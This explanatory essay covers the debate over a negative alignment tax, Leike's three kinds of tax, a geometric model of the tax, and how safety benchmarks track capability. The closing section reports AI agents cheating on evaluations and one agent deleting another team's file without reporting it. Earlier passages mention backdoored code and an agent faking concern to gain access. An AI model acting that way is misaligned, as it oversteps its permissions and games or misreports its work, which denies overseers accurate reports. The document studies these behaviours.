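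Newer models sometimes guess less without losing accuracy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accuracy had not fallen. But this too compares different models, and if the newer one knows more, its extra knowledge could hide a few points of accuracy lost by abstaining.

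## The argument over a negative alignment tax

OpenAI's trait training improved both a model's conduct and its capability scores. Nearly two years earlier, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, had argued that researchers should look for methods with this effect. Its essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax* (September 2024), drew several objections, some of which depend on what people mean by a tax.

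### Adoption out of self-interest

The essay starts from AE Studio's view that safety researchers cannot realistically stop the commercial pressure to build more capable AI. If a safety method makes a model less capable, a developer who uses it loses ground to rivals. If the method doesn't change the model's capability, a developer who doesn't care about safety has no reason to use it. But if it makes the model more capable, even that developer will want it. The LessWrong wiki entry *alignment tax* describes the best case as no tax, but AE Studio argues that a negative tax would be better. AE Studio's ideal method would remove the risk of catastrophe and improve capability so much that nobody could compete without it.

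The essay's first example is RLHF. All the leading developers use it, and AE Studio doubts that concern about catastrophe is the reason. They use it because it makes models much more useful, and it also makes them less toxic and dangerous. The essay cites the difference between GPT-4 and its pre-trained version, as well as Anthropic's finding that RLHF improved its large models.

Another example is o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It was better at multi-step problems and about four times as good on one test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. AE Studio credited both gains to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way.

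AE Studio regards these as weak early examples and expects RLHF to fail on more advanced systems. It has higher hopes for agents whose own goals include the welfare of others, which might make them both safer and better at working with people, though this is still a conjecture. One reader proposed large synthetic datasets that show good values. Tice and colleagues later tested a modest version of that idea, and the model made better choices but lost some capability.

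### The objections

One reader objected that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing. An AI that ignores every instruction is neither, so training it to cooperate improves both almost by definition. In the reader's example of a real tax, a pre-trained model would sometimes write professional code, occasionally with a deliberate hidden backdoor, while the RLHF version would reliably write novice code with no backdoors. A test could score skill and safety separately in that example. GPT-4 became more useful after RLHF, but that result does not separate the two.

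Another reader accepted that RLHF improves both helpfulness and harmlessness when raters reward both. But if a developer told raters to reward only helpfulness, this reader expected the model to become more capable, if anything, since users already complain about refusals. The reader also gave the example of an agent that thinks through each action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable, but also checking whether it is ethical takes slightly longer, so the safety check has a small alignment tax even though the technique as a whole helps.

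AE Studio replied that some techniques can be used for either safety or capability, while others inherently improve both, and it put RLHF in the second group. It also thought that calling refusals a lack of capability was a stretch. This does not really answer the objection, because helpful-only RLHF can make a model useful without making it harmless. Bai and colleagues had compared helpful-only training with training for both helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, and crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only assistant.

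A third objection is that an agent that pursues goals very effectively will do worse at goal A if it must also serve goal B, for the same reason that removing options cannot help a perfect optimiser. Suppose one plan scores 10 on A and 0 on B, and another scores 8 on A and 9 on B. An agent that cares only about A takes the first plan, while an agent that cares equally about both takes the second and scores 2 points lower on A.

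AE Studio answered that a designer could make the welfare of others part of the agent's own goals, and that other social skills may depend on this. Adding the welfare of others to the agent's goals only relabels B, and the agent still gets 8 of A. The point about social skills is stronger, because the arithmetic assumes that both agents can choose from the same plans. People might give an agent they trust access to their accounts, which could make possible a plan that yields 12 of A. However, a selfish agent that convincingly faked concern for others would get the same access.

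A fourth reader pointed out that alignment research could improve capability on average and still leave safe AI harder to build than dangerous AI. If a dangerous system needs 100 units of research and a safe one needs 150, a method that saves 20 units on each leaves the gap at 50 and brings the dangerous system closer. AE Studio agreed, and said it was not celebrating every capability gain from alignment research. Its claim was about methods good enough that developers who want the most capable AI would choose them over less safe ways to get the same capability.

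One reader also disputed whether RLHF counts as a safety method, arguing that it teaches models to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, which hides the remaining problems while making AI more profitable. AE Studio replied that without such techniques, models would explain how to make anthrax to anyone who asked. If the reader is right, RLHF's benefits are ordinary capability gains and are not evidence about the alignment tax.

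### Three kinds of tax

Several of these people were talking about different costs. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while Jan Leike was working on alignment at OpenAI, had already separated them:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the expense of aligning the model, including researchers, human feedback and computing.
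- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between the end of pre-training and a sufficiently aligned model.

Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by the extra computation needed to make up for it. If the aligned model matches the baseline only when it writes two answers and keeps the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it writes 1.3 answers per task on average, so the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, which counts all four answers as extra.)

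For the other two taxes, Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and recalled that the work took about nine months. OpenAI could later do the same work in three months by reusing data and code.

A method that takes work to apply has a positive development tax even if it improves performance. Leike considered the performance tax on usability strongly negative for most uses, because pre-trained models are so hard to direct. But he added that refusals and other restrictions might reduce usability in ways this comparison misses. So AE Studio can be right that RLHF as a whole makes models more useful even if its critic is right that the harmlessness part makes them slightly less useful. Another reader argued that alignment work still costs a company something if the same money would buy more capability elsewhere. This argument concerns the development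 tax and is compatible with both claims.

The real disagreement is about adoption. Suppose helpfulness training makes a model worth 20 more to its developer and costs 5, while adding harmlessness training lowers the model's value by 1 and costs another 2. The full package pays for itself, leaving the developer 12 better off than with the pre-trained model, but helpfulness training alone would leave the developer 15 better off. A developer might still add harmlessness training to avoid lawsuits or bad publicity, but not to gain capability. AE Studio's argument needs a method whose safety part pays for itself, and RLHF's popularity does not show that it is such a method.

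Leike also thought that how large a tax is tolerable depends on how a developer uses the model. In a competitive market, even a 10% performance tax might drive away too many customers. AI systems that do alignment research do not compete for customers, so a much larger tax might be acceptable. If using such systems to align a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%.

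### The angle between safety and capability

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a geometric definition of the performance tax. Young assumes that one direction in the space of a model's activations, v, corresponds to safety and another, c, to some capability, and gives both a length of 1. Alignment training shifts the activations by δ, whose length can be at most B. This limit stands in for a KL penalty. Then

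safety gain = ⟨v, δ⟩

capability change = ⟨c, δ⟩

A pure safety update moves the full distance B along v, which raises safety by B and changes capability by B cos α, where α is the angle between v and c. Young defines the tax rate as the squared length of v's projection onto the capability directions, which is cos²α when there is one such direction. The table shows the results when B is 1.

| Angle between safety and capability | Capability change from a pure safety update | Young's tax rate | Largest safety gain with capability held fixed |
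|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The tax rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120° because squaring the cosine removes its sign, even though the safety update makes the model more capable at 60° and less capable by the same amount at 120°. The rate measures how much a ban on any change in capability would limit the safety gain. At 60°, that ban would also prevent the capability gain, as gradient projection does when it removes the part of a safety step that also helps other tasks.

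Because the sign is missing, Young mistakenly describes an angle near zero as the hard case, in which every gain in safety reduces capability by nearly as much. By the paper's own formulas, safety and capability rise together at that angle, and the hard case is 180°. The formula for the best possible compromise keeps the sign, however, and one corollary describes a "negative tax", in which improving capability also improves safety.

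The geometry also shows why results from a combined training method can mislead. At 120°, an update halfway between the two directions raises both safety and capability by 0.5, even though safety training alone would reduce capability. A developer who saw both scores rise might wrongly conclude that safety training does not reduce capability. At 60°, the halfway update raises both by 0.87, but the developer could instead raise capability by 1 and safety by only 0.5, so some trade-off remains even when the tax is negative. AE Studio likewise says its proposal would improve the available compromises without removing the need to choose among them.

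Young expects part of the tax to shrink as models grow. Unrelated concepts overlap slightly in a network's activations, and the squared overlap between random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 1/64, so a safety update of length 1 would change an unrelated capability by about 0.016. Random overlaps are positive as often as negative, so about half of these changes would be small gains. Overlaps between related concepts may persist at any model size. Persuasive and manipulative writing, for example, both depend on understanding what the reader believes. Young suggests measuring the overlaps in models of different sizes but reports no such measurements. The theory also applies only to small changes, and only if the right safety direction has already been found.

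One of Young's theorems shows that when two safety goals push some capability in opposite directions, holding the capability fixed makes the goals conflict less. The apparent improvement comes from how the paper measures gains. Suppose the goals are at right angles and have overlaps of 0.6 and −0.6 with the capability. Holding the capability fixed narrows the angle between the goals to 56°, and the best equal gain rises from 0.71 to 0.88. But the paper expresses each gain as a share of the largest gain still possible, which the restriction has cut from 1 to 0.8. In the original units, the best equal gain is 0.71 with or without the restriction.

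### Safety benchmarks that track capability

The objection that "useful" and "aligned" are nearly the same measurement has some empirical support. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined 26 chat models' results on a set of capability benchmarks into one score per model. They scored each safety benchmark so that higher means safer, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on it matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

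| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Conversations that people would like (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 78% |
| Equal treatment of groups in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
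| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

GPQA is on the list because its creators meant it for research on supervising models that know more than their supervisors. Scores on about half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that developers can present ordinary capability gains on such benchmarks as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

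These correlations do not measure how a safety constraint affects capability, because they compare models that differ in size, data and many other ways. Suppose three developers' models would score 40, 60 and 80 on capability without safety training, and the training lowers each score by 2 points. If the richer developers have the more capable models and also do more safety training, the three models' safety scores might be 30, 50 and 70. The correlation between capability and safety would be 100%, although the alignment tax is positive for every model. It would also be 100% if the training had raised each capability score by 2 points.

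On the weapons benchmark, for example, models that know less about weapons tend to be much less capable overall. But when O'Brien and colleagues filtered this knowledge out of a model's training text, its general ability hardly changed. The more capable models knew more about weapons mainly because they had more knowledge in general.

Ren and colleagues draw a similar distinction for the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. The score is useful for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, but across chat models it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it also rewards knowledge. For example, if two models are perfectly calibrated on yes-or-no questions, one that is always 70% sure has an expected score of 0.21, and one that is always 90% sure has an expected score of 0.09 (lower is better).

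They want safety research to pursue goals that are measurably separate from general capability, whereas AE Studio wants methods that improve both safety and capability. A method could meet both aims if it improved safety by more than the added capability would explain. For example, suppose safety scores usually rise by half a point for each point of capability. If a method raises capability by 4 points and safety by 10, the added capability explains only about 2 of the 10.

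### Cheating by current models

Newer tests measure how models behave as agents. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was using and did not report the deletion.

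According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reports that the seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A leading model can therefore have a very low rate of cheating. But nobody outside OpenAI can measure how training against cheating affected GPT-6.2 Astra's performance, because they have no version without that training to compare it with.

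Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that cheating depends substantially on how developers train their models, including alignment training. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. The differences among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance.

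*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, finds that the relation between capability scores and the robustness of safety measures is still poorly understood, and recommends reporting the two separately. Cheating makes separate reporting harder because it can inflate a capability score. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to prevent this. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems and gets credit for 10 more by cheating. After training against cheating, it solves 62 and cheats on none. Its score has dropped from 70 to 62, so the tax formula gives a tax of 8 points, even though the model now solves two more problems than before.
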